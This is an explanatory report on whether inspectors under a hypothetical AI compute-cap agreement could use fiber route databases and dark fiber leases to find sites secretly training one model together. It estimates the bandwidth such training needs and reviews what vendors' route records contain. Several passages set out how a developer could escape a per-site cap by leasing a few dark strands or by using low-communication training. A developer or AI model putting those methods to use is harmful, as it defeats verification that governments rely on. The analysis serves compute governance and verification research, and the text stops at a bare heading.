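# Commercial fiber route databases and dark fiber leases as evidence of links between AI sites

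## What an inspector would look for, and the fiber terms needed

Fiber-optic cables carry data as pulses of light through strands of glass. Carriers, the companies that own or operate the cables, usually install more strands than they need, because the digging costs far more than the glass, and they let other firms use the spare ones. A strand with no equipment attached is called dark fiber, and a dark fiber lease is a contract to use it. Commercial fiber route databases are maps of where the cables run. Other companies compile these maps and sell them, as files or through a web tool, to customers such as carriers and data center builders.

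Leases and route maps could matter to the control of AI because they could help show whether a developer is able to train one model across several sites. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and it normally runs on thousands of specialized chips wired closely together. If an agreement capped the AI computing at each site, a developer could build two sites under the cap, run a fast cable between them and train one model on both. Under a cap of 100,000 chips, for example, two sites with 90,000 each would comply, but the developer could train a model on all 180,000. An inspector who had only the two sites' declarations would see no violation, so the inspector would also want to know which sites have a cable between them and who uses it.

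How much a fiber link between sites would help with training is open to dispute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls high-bandwidth connections between chips essential for training frontier systems with current techniques, which would make a low-capacity link between towns a poor substitute for wiring inside a data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the growing success of training across many smaller clusters among the difficulties for inspectors. The number of fiber strands that should concern an inspector depends on how much traffic such training has to move.

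### The agreement assumed, and who could enforce it

Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the AI computing at any one site. Each state declares the location and capacity of its AI facilities, and inspectors may visit these declared sites and count the chips. At first, the inspectors' only information about the cables between sites is what anyone can buy or look up.

No agreement of this kind is in force, and the published proposals are similar but don't set a cap per site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. One H100-equivalent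 is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the separate machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network lets them perform workloads together. Two buildings a hundred miles apart would therefore count as one cluster if a fast enough cable joined them, and one pair of fiber strands with ordinary equipment is fast enough.

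The draft would also require each state to register its clusters, including "associated interconnects", within 120 days and to update the register at least every 90 days. A cable between two sites presumably belongs in the register, though the article is not explicit about this. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Two sites that each declare a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP could be hiding two halves of one run of 1.2 × 10^24. To do so, they would have to deceive the inspectors who must approve the code at each site, so under this treaty cable evidence would be a check on the inspectors' work. It would matter much more under a cap per site with no monitoring of what the chips do.

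*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes limiting connections between chips in the hardware itself. One design fixes a set of chips into a pod, with fast connections inside and severely restricted ones to anything outside. A looser design replaces the fixed pod with an adjustable cap on the number of interconnected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. A site built this way would gain little from a fiber link to another site. But Scher and colleagues judge the security mechanisms in current chips too limited for remote control, so they want the chips gathered where inspectors can reach them.

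Links between sites already have legal weight under one US export rule. The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or roughly 758 H100s at the H100 rating that Scher and colleagues give. A single data center can reach it, and so can several "linked data centers" combined. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule does not cap the size of a site. It works through licenses and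 through records of the data center's customers, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the exporter must obtain and keep. An outsider would have to find out whether two sites are linked, which the operator already knows.

As of early December 2026, there is no international inspectorate that could check for fiber links between AI sites. In July, Accascina wrote that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, whereas International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work inside nuclear facilities (*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, 2026). The British and American AI institutes do test models, under voluntary agreements with the laboratories. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government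 publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States did not join them (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026), and the same week its president told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI (agency report in Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The US government instead has a voluntary accord with six companies, which agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Auditors paid by a company to monitor its models have a much narrower role than inspectors with the power to ask about fiber construction.

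The inspector is therefore hypothetical too, and anyone who took the job would also need help from third countries. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks commentary on a hypothetical US-China agreement, notes that a real regime would depend on the other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training capacity.

### A cable between two towns

Suppose a carrier digs a trench along the 60 miles of highway between two towns and lays a conduit in it, a plastic pipe that protects the cables inside. The carrier then pulls a cable through the conduit with a strand count of 144, meaning it contains 144 optical fibers, or strands. A pair of strands normally carries traffic in both directions, one strand each way. Some years later, a second carrier pays for room in the same conduit and pulls through its own cable, which has 432 strands. A cable with several hundred strands or more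 is called a high-count cable.

The route is the line on the ground that the conduit follows. Here, a single route of 60 route miles has one conduit, two cables and 576 strands. A fiber mile is one mile of a single strand, so the first cable, with 144 strands, holds 60 × 144 = 8,640 fiber miles, and the second, with 432, holds 25,920. Carriers often publish the total route miles and fiber miles of their networks, and dividing fiber miles by route miles gives the average strand count.

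The first carrier attaches lasers and receivers to 24 of its strands and starts selling service. Those 24 are lit and the other 120 are dark. When the carrier wants more capacity, it can light another pair by installing equipment at the two ends and, on long routes, amplifiers in between. This requires no digging and doesn't change the route on the map.

The road between the towns is a long-haul route. Long-haul fiber connects cities, while metro fiber runs within one urban area and branches off to offices, hospitals and data centers. The boundary between the two is a matter of convention. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) mapped the long-haul fiber of the continental United States in *InterTubes*. They counted a link as long-haul if it spanned at least 30 miles, connected population centers of at least 100,000 people, or was shared by at least two providers. A link needs to meet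 only one of these criteria, which makes the definition broad. A ten-mile conduit with two providers qualifies, for example. They arrived at the thresholds by repeatedly refining the map and do not offer them as a standard.

Carriers commonly share a conduit, for the same reason that they lay spare strands. The map in *InterTubes* has 2,411 provider links running through 542 conduits, an average of more than four per conduit. Along the California coast, Qwest installed a conduit between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and AT&T, Sprint, MCI and WilTel pulled their own cables through the portions they had bought or leased. The map's figures are more than ten years old, but conduits seldom go out of use, so an inspector who finds a conduit between two AI sites should expect it to hold several companies' cables.

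Companies that own no cable can still have strands. The right to light a strand is separate from the ownership of the cable, as Lide (2016), in *Dark Fiber Transactions*, explains in a primer for city attorneys, and it changes hands in three main ways:

- A lease gives one customer the sole use of particular strands for a fixed term, often one to five years, against periodic payments.
- An indefeasible right of use, or IRU, gives the sole and irrevocable use of particular strands or capacity for roughly the working life of the cable, typically 20 years, in return for a payment made mostly at the start.
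- A swap is an exchange in which two carriers give each other fiber or capacity instead of, or alongside, money.

The tenant of a strand is whoever holds the right to use it under any of these. Suppose a technology company in the invented case leases 96 strands from the second carrier. The carrier still owns the cable, which may well appear on a map under the carrier's name.

### Four facts from four sources

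An inspector looking at that highway needs to know whether a fiber route exists, how many strands it has, who leases them, and what they carry. People who refer to "a fiber link between the sites" often conflate these facts, but an inspector can be certain of one and know nothing about the next.

The route's existence is the easiest thing to establish. Route databases record it, some carriers publish maps, and construction produces paperwork. *InterTubes* started with carriers' own maps and checked them against right-of-way records, environmental impact statements and filings with government agencies. A route that passes both sites connects them only if the cable enters each building and a technician has joined the strands end to end. Dark fiber contracts commonly specify the points of entry.

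The strand count comes from the carrier's construction records or announcements. Published totals can hide the high-count cable an inspector would care about. For example, a carrier with 600 route miles of 144-strand cable and 60 miles of 864-strand cable has an average of only 209 strands. A contract may also give a strand count, but only for the strands the tenant gets. Lide lists the route, the locations served and the number of strands among the usual contract terms, and adds that the parties may or may not identify the individual strands.

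To learn the tenant's name, the inspector needs the contract, which is occasionally public, or someone who has read it. The cable company Cox published a network map that showed a link between Gainesville and Ocala in Florida, but not where the fiber ran. Durairajan and colleagues searched the web and found a lease agreement showing that Cox was using strands belonging to another carrier, Level 3. No map of cables would have revealed that. According to *Enterprise Services and Dark Fiber Agreements*, a law firm's presentation (Jarrett, Lide and colleagues, 2021), major technology companies are among the principal customers for dark fiber, so it is commercially normal for an AI developer to use a carrier's strands.

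Often only the tenant knows what the strands carry. In a dark fiber deal, as Jarrett and colleagues point out, the tenant installs, configures and upgrades the electronics, and the cable owner supplies only the glass and repairs. A telecommunications regulator is also unlikely to have a record. Lide concludes that in the United States leasing a dark strand is not, in practice, a telecommunications service, because the owner transmits nothing, though he notes that the regulator long hesitated over the point. The evidence therefore has to come from the ends of the fiber, either from the tenant's equipment or from the computers behind it. An agreement could require data centers to produce logs of their use, as suggested in War on the Rocks, and those logs would be more direct evidence than the buried fiber.

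### What makes a path unexplained

A path is a continuous chain of fiber strands from one site to another. It may run through metro fiber in the first town, long-haul fiber along the highway and metro fiber again at the far end, and each stretch may have a different owner. A path between declared sites is unexplained if neither the declarations nor ordinary traffic account for its tenant and purpose.

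The definition has to include both the tenant and the purpose, because AI sites have innocent reasons to have fiber between them. Data centers cluster where cables already run. An operator with two sites copies data from one to the other in case of fire, shifts customers' requests to the less busy site, and buys a second route in case the first is cut. If the 432-strand cable serves a dozen carriers and the site operator rents none of it, ordinary traffic explains the path. The path is also explained if the operator has declared 96 strands for backup and customer traffic and that use needs about that many. It is unexplained if the 96 strands have no declared user, or if the declared use would fill only four of them.

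The label is a reason to ask a question, but it doesn't prove a breach. A War on the Rocks article describes a similar difficulty in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections, but they could not agree on how many. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A cable that joins two halves of a training run looks from the road like any other cable, and inspectors under an AI agreement would probably also be allowed few visits. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections need the approval of a council, initially made up of the United States and China, whose proactive decisions require consensus. An inspector who wanted such a visit because of a line on a commercial map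 might have to convince the government whose site it was.

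## How many fibers a training link needs, and how many new routes have

Whether a high strand count should interest an inspector depends on how much data two sites must exchange to train one model together. The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. Each site then calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) that gives the direction to adjust them. The sites exchange gradients, combine them and update both copies identically before starting the next batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing.

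A gradient has as many values as the model has parameters, so the bandwidth of the link follows from the size of the model:

bandwidth = parameters × bytes per value × 8 ÷ seconds allowed for each exchange

The 8 converts bytes to bits, because engineers measure network capacity in bits per second. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each value takes 2 bytes, and the sites have one second for each exchange. The link then has to carry 10^12 × 2 × 8 = 16 trillion bits per second, or 16 terabits per second (Tbit/s), in each direction.

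### What one pair of strands carries

A pair of strands carries many signals at once, each on its own wavelength of light, called a channel. With 96 channels of 400 gigabits per second (0.4 Tbit/s) each, a pair carries 38.4 Tbit/s in each direction, so the link in the example would fill less than half of it.

That capacity is realistic. A blog of IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, describes systems with 96 or more channels on a fiber, each running at 100, 400 or 800 Gbit/s. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), in which the company's engineers describe the network between its data centers, gives a firmer figure of 51.2 Tbit/s per fiber pair, from 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s. Faster channels usually take up more of the spectrum, so a fiber usually can't carry the maximum number of channels at the highest speed.

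The number of strands also depends on the length of the link. Meta combines channels on one pair only when the link is longer than about 10 km. On shorter links each connection gets its own pair, which takes 64 times as many strands for the same capacity. ZenML's *Scaling network infrastructure to support AI workload growth at hyperscale*, a summary of a talk on Meta's network, describes six-inch conduits that each hold fourteen 864-strand cables, with hundreds of thousands of pairs between major sites. Thousands of strands between neighboring buildings are therefore not unusual. Links longer than 150 km need amplifier sites along the way, and Meta expects these to be large because they would have to serve so many pairs. The invented 60-mile road between two towns is about 97 km long, so a link along it would need combined channels but no amplifier sites.

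### Larger models and shorter exchanges

The weakest assumption in the example is that each exchange can take one second. If the chips sit idle while the gradients travel, the exchange must be much shorter than the computing time to avoid slowing training. Epoch AI estimated the requirement for a hypothetical run much larger than any so far, with 72 trillion parameters and about 3.7 million chips at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in batches of 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days would require an update every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows 5% of that time for the exchange, about a quarter of a second, and concludes that neighboring sites need 6,000 Tbit/s in each direction, or about 120 fiber pairs.

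The formula gives the same result at 2 bytes per value. The gradient is 1,152 trillion bits, which take 0.19 seconds to send at 6,000 Tbit/s, and the light takes another 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Distance adds little delay because light travels a kilometer of fiber in about 5 microseconds, or 60 miles in about half a millisecond.

A developer with two sites of 90,000 chips would have about a twentieth of the chips in Epoch AI's case and would train a smaller model. Suppose it uses the same kind of chip, trains for 100 days and also allows 5% of the time for the exchange. A common rule of thumb is that the best number of parameters and amount of training text each grow with the square root of the amount of computation. That gives about 16 trillion parameters and 440 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also assumes that the best batch size grows with the square root of the amount of text.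 The run would then have about 850,000 updates, one every ten seconds, with half a second for each exchange. The link would need about 500 Tbit/s, which takes ten fiber pairs, or 20 strands.

DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese model, would need an even smaller link. It has 671 billion parameters, and its developer updated them about 235,000 times during training, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Spread over 100 days, that is one update every 37 seconds.

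| Case | Parameters | Bytes per value | Time per exchange | Bandwidth each way | Pairs at 51.2 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, over 100 days | 0.67 trillion | 2 | 1.8 s | 6 Tbit/s | 1 |
| The first example | 1 trillion | 2 | 1 s | 16 Tbit/s | 1 |
| The same model, stricter assumptions | 1 trillion | 4 | 0.25 s | 128 Tbit/s | 3 |
| Two sites of 90,000 chips | 16 trillion | 2 | 0.5 s | about 500 Tbit/s | 10 |
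| Epoch AI's 23 sites | 72 trillion | 2 | 0.19 s | 6,000 Tbit/s | about 120 |

### Networks built for training across sites

Companies that openly train across sites have built much bigger links than most of these. Microsoft has a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on one training job. *Infinite scale* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that large jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single site. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some acquired years earlier, and describes a design for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

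Microsoft gives no strand count or speed for the link, but the fiber mileage it reports gives a rough upper limit on the number of strands. The two sites are about 650 miles apart in a straight line. If Microsoft is counting miles of single strand, as carriers do, and all of that fiber ran between them, the link would have about 185 strands. The network also serves other sites, so the real number is probably lower.

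Meta's links are bigger. *Building Prometheus* (2026), on the network for a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several buildings, gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). At 51.2 Tbit/s per fiber pair, that takes about 313 to 938 fiber pairs (625 to 1,875 strands). Meta doesn't give the distances, and the calculation only holds for links long enough to need combined channels. If the capacities include both directions, the strand counts halve. In its 2025 account, Meta described one such link between AI sites as twice the size of the global backbone it had built over the previous ten years.

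The estimates of 10 pairs and several hundred pairs differ because there are two ways to size a link. The formula gives the minimum that one training job needs if the developer uses data parallelism. Meta instead sizes its network as a fraction of what the chips could send, so the connections out of each building's network can carry roughly 1/4.5 of the traffic the chips inside could generate. Microsoft gives each chip at its Fairwater sites an 800 Gbit/s connection, so 90,000 such chips could send 72 petabits per second between them. Dividing by 4.5 gives 16 petabits per second, the bottom of Meta's range. A network of that size lets engineers split jobs in ways that need far more traffic than data parallelism does, such as putting different parts of the model in different buildings.

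Google and OpenAI have published less. Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), but the exact distances are not public. *Multi-Datacenter Training*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, locates three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha about 15 miles apart, with another about 50 miles away, and describes fiber upgrades in the region. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. At 2 bytes per value, one gradient for a model of that size is 5.4 trillion bits, which a single fiber pair could carry in about a tenth of a second.

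### Training that exchanges less often

Developers can also cut traffic by letting each site make many updates alone before the sites combine their results. The best-known method, DiLoCo, allowed up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, and so needed up to 500 times less bandwidth, according to Epoch AI. In the first example, the link would then average 32 Gbit/s, less than a tenth of a 400 Gbit/s channel. With 1 byte per value, the average falls to 16 Gbit/s, below the 25 Gbit/s threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, though its broader wording might still cover this case. At these speeds, a developer could buy ordinary data service from a carrier instead of leasing dark fiber.

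The savings reduce performance, and nobody has shown by how much at full scale. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the training computation, though two sites would presumably lose less. The largest models trained over the internet by such methods used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional ones. Epoch AI thinks leading companies are unlikely to train this way because they can afford more efficient data centers, but a developer trying to get around a cap on each site would have a reason to accept the loss.

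Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores, is even easier to divide between sites. One site can generate the attempts with a copy of the model that is a few updates old, while the other updates the model. The link then carries text one way and an occasional new copy of the model the other way. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per value takes 40 seconds on one 400 Gbit/s channel. In its INTELLECT-2 project, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate machines to generate attempts for a smaller model.

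### Strand counts on new routes

AI companies now routinely order more strands than the two 90,000-chip sites would need. Technology writer Om Malik reports in *Say Hello to the Internet of AI* (om.co, 2026) that long-haul orders averaged 8 to 12 strands before the AI boom. The largest cloud companies now routinely order 12 to 48 pairs on a route, which is 24 to 96 strands, and some orders have reached 144 to 432. Even 8 strands would carry about 200 Tbit/s with Meta's equipment, more than twelve times the traffic in the first example.

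The largest long-haul order of 2024 at Zayo, a big American carrier, was for 864 strands. TelcoNews mentions a deal for 6,912 strands the same year, 24 times the size of the largest deal four years earlier. The 6,912-strand deal was presumably for metro fiber, since it is eight times the size of Zayo's largest long-haul order.

Strand counts are also rising. In April 2026, Zayo announced 8,000 route miles of construction with more than 15 million fiber miles, an average of more than 1,875 strands. About 3,000 of the route miles are new routes, such as Denver to Chicago, and the rest are overbuilds, which add fiber along Zayo's existing routes. *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025), a white paper from the Fiber Broadband Association, a trade group, describes new routes with several cables of 864 or 1,728 strands each, which is consistent with Zayo's average.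 Zayo's wider program covers more than 15,000 route miles and about 20 million fiber miles. If those totals include the 8,000-mile build, the other 7,000 or so miles average only about 700 strands.

By contrast, Zayo says its whole network has 32 million fiber miles over 224,000 route miles, an average of about 143 strands. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the whole network includes old cables and a lot of metro fiber. Zayo's purchase of another company's fiber business alone added roughly 90,000 metro route miles (Casper, 2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*).

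One carrier's average is also a poor guide to the total number of strands along a route. The United States had about 95,000 miles of long-haul route and 159 million fiber miles in 2024, according to Fiber Broadband Association figures in Compute Law Blog's *Long haul and middle mile fiber for AI data centers*. That is an average of about 1,670 strands, more than eleven times Zayo's, probably because the association counts each route once and adds up the strands of every carrier along it. The average is an estimate, and busy corridors raise it, but it suggests that a typical American long-haul route already has several hundred pairs.

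Individual cables show the same range. Lightpath (2026), a carrier in the northeastern United States, owns a 323-mile system between New York and Ashburn, Virginia, with 864 strands. At Meta's rate, its 432 pairs could carry about 22 petabits per second, within the range Meta gives for a pair of regions. Lightpath is also building a 392-mile route between Columbus and Chicago with several conduits, so it can add cables later without digging again. The announcement doesn't give a strand count for that route.

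### Whether a high count is evidence of joint training

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that even if a developer could make each data center small enough to escape notice, connecting them would take huge amounts of cable and large construction projects that are easy to track. Meta's experience supports this. It writes that in most cases it has to lay more fiber to connect its AI sites because it needs so much.

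But Meta is building for convenience and speed, and a developer with something to hide could settle for fewer fibers. The two 90,000-chip sites need about ten pairs, and the first carrier on the invented highway has 60 dark pairs. Even on a single pair, each exchange would take about five seconds for every ten seconds of computing. Training would take at most 50% longer, and barely any longer if the chips could keep computing while the data traveled. The developer could lease those fibers without digging anywhere between the towns. Microsoft avoided some digging by reusing fiber it already had. Joint training therefore doesn't need a high fiber count unless the model is several times larger than Epoch AI's or the developer insists on a network like Meta's.

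A high fiber count is not sufficient evidence of joint training either. Zayo, for example, intends to keep significant spare capacity on its new routes to sell to others, and Nvidia is one early customer. Ordinary AI sites also need large cables for reasons unrelated to joint training. Compute Law Blog reports that the Fiber Broadband Association thinks the United States must add 214 million fiber miles by 2029, including 66 million for branches that connect new AI campuses to the long-haul network. A further 109 million would go into existing routes, where an inspector comparing two editions of a route map might see no change.

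An inspector would learn more from the number of strands one tenant holds between the two sites than from the total in the cable. Carriers' ordinary customers use little of a cable's capacity. According to om.co, total bandwidth purchases in Zayo's annual report had reached 42.4 Tbit/s by 2024, which is less than one fiber pair can carry with Meta's equipment. A tenant with ten such pairs between two AI sites would have room for twelve times that much traffic. Large cloud companies often lease that many, however, so the inspector would still have to ask what the strands carry.

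## What commercial fiber route databases contain and how they are compiled

An inspector who wanted to know which carriers have fiber near two sites would probably start with a route database, because the search takes minutes. The inspector enters each site's address and sees the nearby lines, each labeled with a company's name. The sellers built these databases for other customers, though. Carriers use them to find fiber they can rent instead of laying their own, developers use them to choose land for data centers, and real estate firms use them to advertise buildings. The records contain what those customers need to shop for a connection, mostly the name of a company to call.

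### The main products

GeoTel, a Florida company founded in 2001, says its fiber route database is the largest. Its Carrier Fiber Routes dataset covers lit and dark fiber on metro routes, long-haul routes and the regional "middle-mile" stretches between them. Customers can license it as files for a geographic information system (GIS), software that stores each line on a map together with a table of facts about it. Common formats are available, including shapefiles and KML, which Google Earth uses. Customers without GIS software can use TeleTracker, a web tool for looking up addresses, clicking on routes and exporting map images. GeoTel lists AT&T, Verizon and Meta among its clients, along with federal, state and local agencies.

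GeoTel doesn't publish its prices. Licenses for the web tool run for one, two or three years, according to GeoTel's *TeleTracker (SaaS)*. According to its *Carrier Fiber Maps and Fiber Route Data by Carrier*, a customer may share the data with third parties only as far as the license allows. An inspector who had to show a map to several governments would need to negotiate permission before buying.

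GeoTel's statements about updates differ. Its *Fiber Maps vs Fiber Route Data* gives quarterly or twice-yearly updates as the norm for leading databases, and its *Dataset Stats* scheduled the first-quarter 2025 deliveries for the last full week of March. But TeleTracker's listing in the marketplace of Esri, the mapping software company, advertises daily updates. Both could be true if GeoTel's staff edit the database every day and send customers new files each quarter. An inspector could not tell from either schedule when anyone last checked a particular line.

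GeoTel's count of carriers is harder to reconcile. In May 2026, its company page listed "1k+" US carriers with fiber and 5.2 million route miles. By August, the page listed "7.5k+" carriers and 5.7 million miles. In July, GeoTel was publishing the older figures in a company summary and the newer ones in *What Are Fiber Maps?*, a guide for customers. The newer carrier count is more than seven times the older one, but the mileage is only about a tenth higher.

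If both changes are real, the 6,500 or so added carriers average only about 77 miles each. That is possible, since the United States has many small rural and municipal networks. GeoTel may also have changed what it counts, and the larger number could include every company that serves a building in its separate dataset of buildings with fiber, even if GeoTel has no map of that company's routes. An old press item, MCADCafe's *GeoTel and Burns & McDonnell Form Alliance to Assist Businesses*, gave the count as 605.

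A buyer should therefore ask how many carriers have routes in the file, how many of them supplied the routes themselves, and when GeoTel last checked each route. The buyer should also ask whether a cable counts twice when two carriers use it, as it probably does. Zayo's network alone is more than twice as long as all the country's long-haul routes combined, so GeoTel's total, which is in the millions, must consist mostly of local fiber and of different carriers' networks along the same roads. For an inspector, a list of the carriers with mapped routes in the two counties where the sites stand would be more useful than national totals.

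FiberLocator, GeoTel's main American competitor, belongs to CCMI, a seller of telecommunications data. *Member Profile*, an interview published by the carrier trade association INCOMPAS, describes it as a web tool with maps from hundreds of carriers, thousands of data centers and millions of buildings with fiber. By its own account, FiberLocator adds data every week. Carriers are its largest group of users, and others include large companies, real estate firms and consultants.

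FiberLocator has sold its data in small amounts. An older description from CyrusOne, a data center company, lists a map of a single location, an individual subscription and an account for several users. Customers can also write programs that request the routes within a chosen radius of an address, and FiberLocator returns them as GeoJSON, a text format for shapes on a map. An inspector could request the routes around each of two sites and see which carriers appear in both results. Each request covers only a small area, so following a carrier along the 60 miles between two towns would take many requests. In May 2026, FiberLocator (2026) announced a new platform for July with several price tiers and more options for downloading. The company promised "transparent pricing" but did not include prices in the announcement.

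TeleGeography is a research firm best known for its free map of submarine cables. It licenses the data behind its maps by the year, as JSON and GeoJSON files, and sends customers a new copy whenever it updates a map. The four datasets cover submarine cables, cloud computing regions, internet exchanges (buildings where networks connect to each other) and data center sites. None of them contains routes on land. TeleGeography also sells a separate subscription, the *Transport Networks Research Service*, which has profiles of 455 carriers and more than 650 cables and lets users search for carriers by city. An inspector could use it to learn that a carrier sells service in the towns where two AI sites are located, but not which road the carrier's cable follows.

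TeleGeography's records of submarine cables are much fuller than anything the land databases advertise. They list each cable's owners, landing points and actual or planned service date, and subscribers also get TeleGeography's data on who has purchased capacity. Two AI sites on different continents might therefore leave a clearer commercial record than two sites an hour's drive apart.

InfraNav covers the countries that the American sellers mostly leave out. HIP Consult, a Washington advisory firm that works in emerging markets, built it for operators and investors in those markets. The database maps more than 4 million kilometers (about 2.5 million miles) of fiber on land. InfraNav claims some coverage in 140 countries, with a focus on Africa, Latin America and Asia, where it updates its network data at least once a year and in some markets every quarter. Its simplest product, InfraNav Locator,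 starts at $95 a month and has a free trial. InfraNav is also more open than its competitors about the limits of its data. It says that it hasn't mapped every network and that its routes are accurate to street level but not to engineering standards.

Some software for choosing building sites also includes fiber routes. Transect's *Fiber Optic & Data Center Info* describes an optional map layer with about 500,000 miles of fiber in the 48 contiguous states. Transect plans to update the layer every two months, and its agreement with the data provider prohibits exports. LandGate, which sells data on land and energy, claims more than 1.2 million miles in Kaiser's *Data Centers and Fiber Networks*. Three sellers give totals of 0.5, 1.2 and 5.7 million miles for roughly the same area. They surely differ in how much local fiber they include and how they count shared cables, so the seller with the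 largest total doesn't necessarily have the best map of any one highway.

### What a route record holds

Transect has published the clearest list of fields. The table compares it with the fields GeoTel names in its guides and those LandGate advertises in *Fiber Network Data & Analysis*.

| Field | What it records | Transect | GeoTel | LandGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The line on the map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
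| Carrier | The company that operates the line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | The company that owns the line | Yes, with the previous owner | Yes | Yes |
| Basis of use | Owned, leased or held under an IRU | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Route type | Long-haul, regional or metro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lit or dark | Whether the fiber is in use | Yes, or a mix | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Operational, idle, abandoned or under development | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
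| Placement | Overhead or underground | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Length | Miles of route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strand count | Number of strands in the cable | Not listed | Not listed | Claimed |
| Tenant | Who uses particular strands | Not listed | Not listed | Claimed |
| Conduit owner | Who owns the buried pipe | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Build date | When the cable went in | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

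A listed field may be empty, as Transect warns about its own fields. The values are also coarse: the first carrier's cable on the invented highway, with 24 lit strands and 120 dark ones, would appear as a mix of lit and dark, and so would a cable with 120 lit and 24 dark. The basis of use is the most informative field for an inspector. If a carrier holds a line under an IRU, somebody else owns the cable, and the inspector knows to look for a contract.

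No seller lists a build date, but an inspector could sometimes estimate one. A line that changes from "under development" to "operational" between two updates probably went into service within those two months. Because Transect doesn't allow exports, the inspector would have to record each update by hand.

GeoTel's public materials don't establish whether it ever records strand counts. The company says its data has dozens of fields, including "capacity" and the locations of splice points, where technicians join lengths of fiber. Capacity could mean the number of strands, the speed of the service on offer or a broad category. The public outline of the data structure in GeoTel's *Telecom GIS Data* lists only coverage and location indicators, network assets and site locations. To find out, a buyer would have to ask for the data dictionary, which defines every field, and a sample of real records.

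LandGate claims to have strand counts, conduit capacity and even the names of "hyperscale tenants" (the largest cloud companies). This would be very valuable to an inspector if it were true of most routes, but the evidence for it is a few lines of sales copy. The copy mentions tenants in a passage about valuing fiber networks as investments, so it may describe work that an analyst could do with the data rather than a field in each record. An inspector could easily test the claim by asking for the record of a cable whose strand count is already public, such as Lightpath's between New York and Ashburn. LandGate could have copied that count from the announcement, though, so a second test on a cable whose owner had never published a count would be better.

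Some carriers' route files are public. Montgomery County, Maryland, has put five companies' routes, dated 2017 to 2019, on its map server. The county's *All Layers and Tables (UltraMontgomery/Fiber_Routes_Commercial)* lists the fields in each file. Apart from display settings, they are a name, a folder, two free-text notes and a length. The column names match those that GIS software creates when it converts a Google Earth file, so the county probably received simple drawings of routes. Zayo's file also has columns describing US states, which presumably came from a boundary map merged into it.

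The county's files have no column for strands, tenants or build dates, although someone could have typed such details into the notes. Line names can also reveal links between sites, which have no field of their own. In the file for a company that the county calls DF&I, one line is named "ByteGrid to Tier Point" and another is an alternative path between the same two places. ByteGrid and TierPoint are data center companies, so whoever named the lines recorded a link between two data centers. An inspector should therefore read the free text in route files as well as the formal fields.

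If carriers send similar drawings to the commercial sellers, the sellers need another source for strand counts. The companies and agencies that own cables routinely record strand counts and tenants, but those records stay with them. North Carolina's transportation department, for instance, keeps a register of its own fiber that lists each cable's strand count, use, owner and installation date. GeoTel's *Fiber Maps Tie Businesses Together* notes that a carrier's transport department has to know which customers each strand serves so that it can tell who is affected by an outage.

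### How sellers gather the routes

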